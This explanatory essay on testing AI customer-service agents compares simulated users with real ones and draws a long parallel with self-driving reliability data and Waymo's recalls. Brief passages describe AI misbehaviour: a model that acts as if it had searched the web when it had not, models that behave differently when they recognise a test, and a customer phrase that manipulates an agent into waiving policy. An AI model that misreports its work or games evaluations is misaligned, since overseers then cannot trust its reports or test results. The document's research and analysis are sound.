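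A test can be very good at finding faults and useless for estimating how often they occur in real use. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) compared simulated drivers with and without strategies for provoking errors. With the strategies, 82.7% of conversations failed, compared with 19.2% without them, and each conversation revealed about three times as many distinct failure types. The strategies clearly help engineers find faults, but neither percentage measures how often real drivers will have trouble.

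Balanced datasets are useful for testing how an agent handles rare intents. According to *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?*, the Bitext customer-service set has 26,872 generated question-and-answer pairs for 27 intents, or about 1,000 per intent. That is plenty for testing a rare intent among the 27, but it doesn't help with intents outside the list. A company would also have to reweight the results by its own traffic before using them as a forecast.

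Coverage is the hardest of the three to check, because a simulator can stop producing new failures while the agent still has undiscovered ones. Suppose the shop's agent has 200 failure types that each occur once in 10,000 requests, but the simulated customers can trigger only 60 of them. After 50,000 simulated conversations, the shop will have found nearly all 60, and new ones will have stopped appearing. The other 140 will still cause 700 failures a month among real customers. A Good–Turing estimate wouldn't reveal the problem, because it estimates the chance that the simulator produces a new type of failure, not the chance that a real customer does.

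### Why do generators favour typical cases?

A language model writes by choosing from the words that are likely to come next, so rare phrasings and situations seldom appear in its test cases. Asking for unusual cases helps, but the model may then produce familiar ones, such as an expired coupon or a name with an apostrophe. It also can't write a test about the shop's R7 code unless somebody has told it what R7 means.

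Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured how narrow simulated users are in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations with real users from the public WildChat logs, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A model described how each user behaved, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers then scored the difference in how often real and simulated users fell into each group, with 0 meaning no difference. On coding, two sets of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. The gaps on writing were larger.

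Mehri and colleagues distinguish simulators with low recall, which leave out things that real users do, from simulators with low precision, which do things that real users rarely do. Gemini had both faults, because it seldom wrote the terse, bossy messages that real programmers send, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. Low recall is worse for finding rare failures, because a reviewer can throw out an unrealistic conversation but can't review one that the simulator never produced.

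Using several models helps only if they behave differently. Nearly a third of the comparisons between simulators showed very similar behaviour, especially within a model family. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.4 reduced the gap on coding from 0.246 to 0.226, still far above 0.028. *PRISM-X* (2026) also found that simulated users varied less than real people, and that this difference was largest in conversations about emotional wellbeing.

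**Model collapse.** Researchers first studied the loss of rare cases as a training problem. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained models on the output of earlier models and found that the tails of the original data disappeared. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that once generated data lacks the tail, adding more of that data eventually stops improving the model.

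In the shop's Zipf example, a random sample of 500 requests contains about 210 of the 1,000 kinds. If a simple generator copies the frequencies in that sample to produce 500 new requests, they will include only about 150 kinds. A generator built from those new requests will lose more, and no later generation can recover a kind that has dropped out. Real language models can combine what they know into cases they haven't seen, so they should lose kinds more slowly. *Clinical Model Autophagy* argues that medical models trained on model-written patient records could lose rare diseases in the same way, though it doesn't measure the effect.

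Testing with generated cases doesn't carry the same risk of collapse, because the cases don't have to be used to train the next model. The shop can generate cases, run them and delete them without changing the agent's model. A narrow test set leaves failures undiscovered but doesn't create any. The shop can also generate more wholesale orders if it has too few. But if it then trains its agent on the simulated conversations, the risk of collapse returns.

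**A parallel from driving.** A simulator can look realistic in ordinary conditions and still have almost no tail. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, investigated why traffic simulators fail to reproduce real collision rates. They predicted vehicles' acceleration a fifth of a second ahead and measured how far the real acceleration was from the prediction, in standard deviations. Many simulators draw these deviations from a bell curve. In the real data, deviations of more than five standard deviations were on average about 70,000 times as common as a bell curve implies. The researchers fitted a shifted power law instead:

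chance of a deviation larger than s = (1 + s ÷ a)^(1/k)

where a is positive and k is negative. For large deviations, this falls far more slowly than a bell curve. In simulations of human drivers, the bell curve produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles, when the real rate of about two per million miles implies about 70. The power law produced 3.1 crashes per million miles, which was statistically consistent with the real rate.

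The repair worked because each deviation is a single number, so the researchers could fit a curve to many ordinary deviations and extend it to rare ones. Nobody has a similar curve for what customers might ask a shop to do.

### How do simulated users compare with real ones?

Agents usually do better with simulated customers than with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then had 31 models play the same customers. A GPT-5.2 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. A company that relied on the most lenient simulator would expect 22% of tasks to fail, but 36% failed with people.

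| Measure | Real people | Simulated users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages (simulator: GPT-4o) | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite messages (simulator: GPT-4o) | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Conversations with at most 50 words from the customer | 89.0% | 22.4% | Alcobaça and colleagues |
| Conversations with eight or more customer messages | 10.6% | 25.2% | Alcobaça and colleagues |
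| Failures that reviewers blamed on the agent alone | 24.5% | 48.9% | Seshadri and colleagues |

Simulated customers make the agent's work easier by giving it the details it needs. One might open with her full name, email address, order number and order date, while a real customer would write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah." In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), real users repeated themselves less and needed 34 words to convey each part of a task, 40% fewer than any simulator tested. A pilot with simulated customers may therefore miss failures that begin with a vague request.

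The results with people aren't a perfect standard either, because participants can misread their instructions. Participants also judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check marked as failures to be successes. The true gap between simulated and real customers could therefore be larger or smaller than 14 points.

The result also depends on which model plays the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent, Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Simulated customers didn't always make tasks too easy, though. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the US. Some of that difference is chance, because the researchers had chosen those tasks for their bad results in simulation.

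A simulator may get the overall success rate right but still cause the wrong failures. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) compared simulators with 483 conversations between people and an agent on τ²-bench tasks. Some simulators caused too many failures in which the agent couldn't verify the customer's identity or handed over cases needlessly. They also built simulated customers from records of real ones and gave them the same tasks. When the agent was at fault with both the real customer and the simulated one, they checked whether it had made the same kind of mistake. The best method had an F1 of 0.24 out of 1, which is low even considering that agents vary from run to run and the same person trying again wouldn't always get the same failure.

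Making simulated customers more lifelike doesn't reliably bring success rates closer to those with real people. Without personas, the gap between success rates with simulators and with people was 9 to 21 percentage points. With personas, it ranged from 5 to 54 points. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their own findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulators' habits became more human, but the average gap in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

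**Models trained to act as users.** Another approach is to train a model on real users' messages. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that one such model, UserLM-8b, produced more varied conversations than GPT-4o, and that assistants performed worse with it. But their lower scores don't prove that UserLM-8b was more realistic, and in Zhou and colleagues' tests it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* found that for most trained simulators, 19% to 51% of messages revealed nothing about the task, compared with 7% for real users. It also found that a newer version of UserLM came closest to real conversations overall.

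A user simulator's mistakes can look like the agent's. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), 137 of 500 simulated tasks failed with an ordinary simulator and 34 with an improved one. The agent chose the right tool 99.98% of the time in a sample of these conversations, so it rarely caused the failures. The ordinary simulator had skipped steps, done them in the wrong order or ended conversations too early. Counting all of its failed tasks against the agent would have wrongly put the agent's failure rate at 27%.

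A company can check its simulator by comparing the simulated users with its real customers. *DIAL* (2025) proposes counting how often a chatbot has each kind of problem with real and simulated users, then comparing the two distributions. Such checks are not yet routine. Jiang and colleagues, whose customer-service agents are in production, write that they haven't yet measured how closely their simulator matches real use.

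### What have generated cases found?

An imperfect simulator can still find faults before customers encounter them. At Nubank, simulated conversations exposed failed tool calls and a setup that lacked the software to read the model's tool calls. They also helped the bank choose a new model from 29 configurations, which Alcobaça and colleagues tested in over 16,000 simulated conversations. The configuration they picked failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use. The team revised the prompt to reduce those failures, then tested the new model with real customers. The share of cases that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points.

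These are strong results for finding failures, but they don't show that the simulator produced rare cases, because a missing piece of software affects common requests too. Snowglobe's maker also co-wrote the study. The simulator generates the tools' replies, so it can't show how the bank's real systems behave. An unexpected reply from a payment system, such as "account closed, funds held", would appear only if the simulator happened to generate it.

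The simulator was less reliable for comparing versions of the agent. It ranked the best and worst of four versions correctly but swapped the middle two. A random ordering would get the best and worst right one time in twelve, so this is modest evidence that the simulator can rank versions. A simpler simulator, made by prompting two models, ranked the best version last.

Generated cases have a clear advantage over any sample of past traffic because they can include things that haven't happened yet. Before the shop launches its loyalty credit, for example, no log contains a question about it. A model given the terms can write 200 such questions the day before the launch, and a member of staff can check the answers.

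### Starting from real conversations and incidents

Replaying real conversations keeps the mix of requests realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used these counts to forecast the model's behaviour after release, then compared the forecasts with real use.

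For the kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for predictions based on a set of difficult prompts. Those prompts also came from real users, but OpenAI had selected them because they had caused trouble before, so a realistic mix seems to matter even when every prompt is real. Forecast rates were mostly within two to five times the true rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for a fault in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Assuming no change was about as accurate overall, because many rates barely moved.

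Replay also avoids the problem that models can recognise artificial tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of records from standard tests as tests, compared with only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The standard tests included exam questions and coding tasks, so simulated customers may be harder to recognise.

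Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their tools depend on data that has since changed. A shop can't issue last month's refund again as a test. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools for OpenAI's internal coding agent. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

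For rare failures, the shop can use a model to generate variations on a single real incident, much as Huang and colleagues did to test their explanations of failures. Suppose the shop's agent misread "account closed, funds held" because it treats any unfamiliar payment status as "processing". The model can write cases that have the same cause but change the product, the amount, the customer's wording and the status message. Someone who knows the policy then removes the impossible cases and writes the correct result for each remaining one. The shop runs each of these cases several times, before and after the fix.

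This can turn one rare failure into 50 tests of the same weakness and show whether the fix works for more than the original message. The failures the shop finds this way will mostly resemble the one it started with. The shop would find an unrelated fault, such as putting R7 goods back on sale, only through a separate incident or if somebody thought to test for it.

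## What has self-driving shown about rare cases?

Self-driving cars have shown that a system can crash much less often than people do and still fail repeatedly in particular situations. Some of these situations are rare, such as a police officer disappearing from view while directing traffic, but others come up every school day, such as a school bus flashing its red lights. Companies reported California's main public measure of progress for over a decade, but it was a poor guide to how the cars handled either kind of situation.

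### What did California count?

A disengagement occurs when a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode or its safety driver takes over. The software can start one with a warning, or the driver can start one because carrying on seems unsafe. From 2014, California required companies with testing permits to report their disengagements every year. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), the reports list the date, place and cause of each disengagement and the monthly mileage of each car.

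Test cars drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the state DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog published figures for three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. The largest is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel.

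| Company | Test miles in 2025 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

A year earlier, Nuro's cars had averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement. The drop is too large to be chance. Nuro's software might have become worse, its cars might have moved to harder streets, or its safety drivers might have been told to take over sooner.

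### Did the cars become more reliable?

Statisticians have used these data to estimate reliability growth, the rate at which failures become rarer as engineers fix faults. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) treats the disengagement rate as a proxy for a car's reliability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, fitted a simple growth model to 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019:

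expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

Here α sets the starting rate and β the trend. If β is negative, disengagements per mile fall by the same percentage every month.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month | Clearly different from no change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | Yes |
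| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | No |

A decline of 7% a month would reduce Cruise's disengagement rate by more than 80% in two years. Waymo's decline looked nearly statistically significant at first, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements were independent. Once Pan, Hong and Xie allowed for this extra variation, they couldn't rule out that Waymo's rate had stayed the same.

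A falling disengagement rate doesn't prove that a car is becoming safer. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider growth models a powerful tool for forecasting Waymo's disengagements and recommend them for planning tests. But they warn against using the forecasts to decide whether a car is safe enough.

Disengagements are an imperfect measure of danger, partly because they depend on the safety driver as well as the car. A nervous driver may take over when nothing is wrong. Sometimes the car and driver both miss a danger and luck prevents a crash, so the data don't include it. Drivers may also pay less attention as the software improves, in which case disengagements fall faster than the danger does.

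The other reason is that a software update can make a car worse. A growth model keeps predicting the old trend until the next failure, so it is least reliable just after an update, when the company most needs to know whether the car is safe.

### What replaced disengagement reports?

California has now dropped the measure. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV explains that companies had to report every deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones, and that this didn't provide "meaningful safety insights". The DMV also never designed the reports for comparing companies, although the table above makes such comparisons easy.

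The reports also left out commercial service, because companies with deployment permits didn't have to report disengagements in it. Waymo's post *Advice not control* states that its fleet was driving over four million miles a week in February 2026. That weekly figure is more than all the California test miles the company reported for 2025.

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must now report system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, though some provisions take effect later. A system failure is a malfunction that stops the software from driving reliably and causes a test driver to take over. The version proposed in February defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second,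 with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Police can also issue a notice to a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

These measures should contain fewer false alarms, but they may miss early warnings. Zhao and colleagues point out that many disengagements were near misses. If a driver takes over because the car is heading for a closed lane while all its equipment is working, the event may not count as a system failure.

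Before a company can offer rides commercially, its cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure rule out only failures that happen more often than about once every 17,000 miles. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

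Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a probability p of 0.0000000109 per mile. The formula used earlier for test requests then gives the distance needed for 95% confidence:

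n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. One death during testing would raise that distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, so the test is now practical. But the evidence comes from commercial service, which already exposes the public to whatever risk there is. The calculation also assumes that the cars and conditions stay the same, but Waymo changes its software much more often than every 16 months.

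Evidence from before the road test can reduce the number of test miles needed. Zhao and colleagues start with an assessor's confidence that a car meets its safety goal, then make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. By their formula, she would need about 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If she starts only 50% sure, she would need about 273 million, almost the same as in the RAND calculation. The 90% is hard to justify, because nobody can yet prove that a machine-learning system will drive correctly.

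### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to learn from as well as to measure. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who study automated driving, call this the "curse of rarity". Most miles are uneventful and contain almost no information about how to handle danger, so a learning system has to extract a weak signal from a huge amount of ordinary driving.

Suppose a dangerous situation occurs with probability p per mile, and the system learns by averaging a correction over n miles. Only about n × p of those miles affect the correction, so its relative error is roughly

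1 ÷ √(n × p)

A self-driving system needs about 100 examples of a rare situation to get the error down to 10%. If the situation occurs once in a million miles, collecting them takes 100 million miles, and a situation ten times rarer takes a billion. This assumes that ordinary miles add no noise to training. If they do add random noise, as in Mobileye's argument, the data needed grows with 1/p² instead of 1/p, where p is the probability that the situation occurs in a given mile.

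Importance sampling can help here too, for example by having other cars cut in more often in a simulator. But somebody has to know which moments are dangerous. Simulating thousands of extra cut-ins won't teach a car what to do when a van hides the officer directing traffic.

### How safe is Waymo on average?

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents an independent July 2026 study of Waymo's overall safety by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They had 64 crashes of the kind people typically report to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes.

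The comparison took a lot of judgment. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while around half of all human drivers' crashes go unreported. The researchers therefore removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, which left 736 crashes from all companies, and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so the researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo.

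The 68% reduction is based on 64 crashes, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 59% to 75%. Results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

The study is good evidence about ordinary crashes, but 50 million miles is too few to compare death rates. At the rate in the RAND calculation, human drivers would cause an average of about half a death over that distance, so self-driving cars that were exactly as deadly would have a 58% chance of causing none.

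### School buses and closed lanes

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo reported to NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, that with the new software a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the lights were still flashing (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo knew of 12 police citations but no collisions. It finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025.

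In November 2026, the regulator began investigating whether that fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and that Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March.

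Waymo's freeway problems also came back after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six April cases in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

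Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them.

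Waymo also issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic. The second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily obstructed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo completed the update for directed traffic on 6 November. As of 30 November, it was working on a remedy for closed lanes and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

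### Which of these situations were rare?

The most persistent failures involved fairly common situations. The filings on school buses and construction zones don't include how often cars handled these situations correctly, so the middle column is based on judgment.

| Situation | Rare for the whole fleet? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School bus with flashing lights | No, it occurs every school day | The car stopped, then drove on to avoid blocking the bus |
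| Closed freeway lane | No, although the layout of signs and cones varies | The car didn't recognise the closure, or gave priority to avoiding another hazard |
| Officer directing traffic, then obstructed | Probably, although officers often direct traffic | The car didn't respond properly to the officer's directions |
| Police rolling roadblock | Probably | The car tried to pass |
| Flooded lane on a fast road | Usually, but a storm can expose many cars to it at once | The car might slow down without stopping |

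The last row comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers a May 2026 recall. The cars had detected the possible flood, but detecting the danger wasn't enough to avoid it.

The school-bus fault resembles the conflict between refund rules in the coffee-grinder example. Stopping for a school bus and keeping out of its way are both sensible rules, but the new software applied the second when it should have applied the first. More examples of unusual vehicles might not have prevented this error.

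The repeated failures also don't fit Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling, in which almost every surprise is new. Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses and closed lanes again after the company had identified the problem and installed a fix. Incidents also came in clusters, with 12 of the 13 construction-zone cases in the spring happening on two days. When every car runs the same software, one unusual closure can cause several of them to fail.

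Waymo can have a low crash rate and still have these failures. If it drove as much in the autumn as it did in February, its 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days amount to about one per two million miles. None caused a collision, so they don't affect the crash rate. But a car moving at speed through a construction zone seriously endangers the people working there, and the DMV's order addressed that danger rather than Waymo's overall crash rate.

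### Remote assistance

Robotaxi companies handle many rare cases by connecting the car to a remote assistant, who looks at the situation from an office and answers a question, such as whether a traffic light is red. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a Senate investigation report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes this reliance on people as largely unknown to the public before 2026.

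Koopman argues that robotaxis aren't yet viable for general use without such help, and that it works only under four conditions:

1. **The car recognises that it needs help.** Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone has no reason to ask about it.
2. **The assistant understands the situation.** The live view may not be enough if, for example, the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
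3. **The assistant has enough time and control to fix the problem.** Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
4. **The assistant rarely makes dangerous mistakes.** If the car asks because it can't tell whether a light is red, it can't check the answer either.

The fourth condition failed in Austin on 12 January 2026. Koopman's *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* describes a robotaxi that sent its remote assistant the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" and then drove past the stopped bus, as three human drivers also did. A preliminary report by federal investigators, which Koopman cites, found that a remote operator's mistake contributed to the error. Retraining the driving software wouldn't prevent an assistant from giving a wrong answer.

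Even good assistants can't keep up if too many cars ask for help at once. Koopman gives a power outage as an example and warns companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes too. Suppose each of 3,000 cars normally asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes a minute. That would keep about 25 assistants busy, so having 70 seems generous.

Suppose an outage affects 1,000 of the cars, and each one reaches a dark traffic light after every three minutes of driving and asks what to do. Answering them all promptly would take about 250 assistants. Even if all 70 assistants helped only these cars, each car would get an answer about once every 14 minutes and would spend around ten of those minutes waiting in the road. The company could let cars treat dark lights as four-way stops without asking, but then no person would check their decisions during a blackout.

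## Where does the comparison with self-driving fail?

The comparison fails mostly because a company can delay, check or reverse much of what a software agent does, so an agent can be useful at a failure rate that nobody would accept in a car. But agents' failures are harder to notice and count, and a company may know less about its own agent than the public knows about Waymo's cars.

### The march of nines

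Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave the strongest version of the comparison in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Around 2014, he rode through Palo Alto in an early Waymo car. He remembers the ride as perfect, and it made him think self-driving was very close. More than a decade later, he said it was still nowhere near done.

Karpathy describes progress in reliability as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Each further nine means failing a tenth as often, and Karpathy thinks each takes about the same amount of work. A good demo shows only the first nine. He guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, and he expects production software to improve just as slowly, because one mistake could leak millions of people's Social Security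 numbers.

This is one engineer's recollection and not a measured law. Cruise's disengagement data are at least roughly compatible with it, since a rate that falls 7% a month takes about 32 months to drop to a tenth. For the imaginary shop, the nines look like this:

| Success rate | Failures in a month of 50,000 requests | Requests without a failure needed to show it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
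| 90% | 5,000 | 29 |
| 99% | 500 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 50 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 5 | 29,956 |

Even if the engineering work stays constant, each added nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes ten times as much testing. For a self-driving car, that means ten times as many miles. The shop can run ten times as many test conversations with its agent in parallel, which takes more computers and reviewers but not necessarily more time.

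Patel also objected that much of the decade in self-driving went into basic perception and enough common sense to handle a slightly unfamiliar scene, and that language models already have a good deal of both. Putting an agent to work in a new field might then be more like moving a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. He added that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy doubted that models generalise that well, but he agreed on the economics, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

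Events since then support Patel's view on speed. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes Karpathy as saying that "things have changed fundamentally" for agents as of December, only two months after the interview. But common sense doesn't include a company's private rules, and an agent that has started to work well may still be several nines short of the reliability its job requires.

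### What makes software agents easier to trust?

The shop's biggest advantage over a self-driving car is time. A car at 60 mph covers 27 metres in a second, but the shop can hold every refund until the evening and check the day's list for duplicates and odd amounts. If that check stops 90% of the wrong refunds, only a tenth as many go out, without any improvement to the agent. The shop can also show the customer a preview or reverse a mistaken store credit. But some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that gives one customer's address to another.

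Replaying old cases is also quick. If a new version of the agent takes two minutes per request, 200 copies can work through last month's 50,000 requests in a little over eight hours. Car companies can replay recorded drives too, but as soon as the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the recording no longer shows what the driver behind would have done. A customer's recorded replies have the same problem once the agent asks a new question. But many of the shop's requests need only one or two messages, so there is less that can go wrong in the replay.

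A company can also refuse whole classes of work. The shop could remove the refund tool for wholesale orders, and the model then couldn't refund one however confused it was. Car companies set limits too, such as keeping off freeways, but *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that an unforeseen event can force a car outside its limits at short notice, and the car then needs a safe response while it is still moving. An agent can also end up outside its limits, for example when a routine return turns into a legal threat halfway through, but it can usually stop there.

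For a car, stopping can itself be dangerous. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that stopped to avoid a crash and got in the way of emergency crews. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of interference by robotaxis, and the fire department later put the number at 74. None definitively harmed anyone, but crash counts don't include the risk of delaying fire engines. A concert also overloaded the mobile network and stranded robotaxis on a street unrelated to the event.

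A paused refund just waits in a queue, but the shop has to choose where the agent pauses. If the agent stops after cancelling an old order and before placing the replacement, the customer may lose the last lamp in stock. Pausing before the first change is nearly always safe, except when a deadline is about to pass.

### What makes them harder to trust?

Cars have an obvious unit of exposure, the mile. Pan, Hong and Xie suggest task-hours or tool calls for agents, and the choice can reverse a comparison between two shops, even if each handles 10,000 conversations.

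| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 15 |
| Tool calls per conversation | 3 | 10 |
| Failures per 1,000 conversations | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Failures per 10,000 tool calls | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Shop A's agent looks better per conversation and worse per tool call. Customers care more about the result per conversation, but comparing results per tool call may be fairer to an agent that does harder work.

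Most companies also have no human baseline. The shop probably doesn't know how often its staff refund the wrong amount, because nobody has checked a random sample of their work. Koopman and Widen think a comparable baseline is hard to establish even for cars, which have decades of police reports and insurance records. The shop can fix this more easily than a car company can. It could have reviewers grade a mix of staff and agent cases without knowing which are which.

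The range of tasks is a less clear difference. Karpathy said that driving is only one of thousands of things people do, and that software engineering has "more surface area". This breadth makes a general-purpose agent much harder to test than a car, especially when its owner can connect a new tool at any time. But a returns agent with 15 tools arguably has a narrower job than a robotaxi in San Francisco. A company can choose how broad its agent's job is, and it should treat each new tool as an expansion of that job and test it separately.

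Model updates can change an agent's behaviour for every customer at once. Software updates can do the same to a fleet of cars, as Waymo's school-bus failures showed, but Waymo decides when to update its own software. A shop that uses a hosted model may depend for updates on a provider that also serves thousands of other businesses.

Pan, Hong and Xie cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. This weakens the common safeguard of having one agent check another. If an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and an independent checker misses 1% of those errors, one in every 10,000 refunds is an uncaught error. If the checker tends to fail on the same cases as the agent and misses half of the errors, 50 in every 10,000 are.

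Users also adapt. People have disabled robotaxis by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet, and Karpathy asked what the equivalent would be for other kinds of AI. Whoever places the cone has to stand next to the car and can stop only one at a time. A customer who finds a sentence that makes the shop's agent waive the return window can post it online, and 500 people might try it the same evening. A request that used to arrive once a year is then common. Estimates from a pilot don't account for this, because the pilot's customers had no such sentence to copy.

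Finally, outsiders appear to have no public record for agents comparable to the one for self-driving cars. California's disengagement reports were a poor measure, but regulators and journalists could combine mileage, recalls and citations to spot a pattern. Pan, Hong and Xie call for registries that publish how many agents are in use and how much work they do, because incident reports without those totals can reveal causes but not rates.

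### A false tip that went unnoticed

An AI agent's failure can be harder to notice than a car crash, which usually has witnesses. The failed task can look complete, and the people it affects may have no reason to suspect that an agent was involved.

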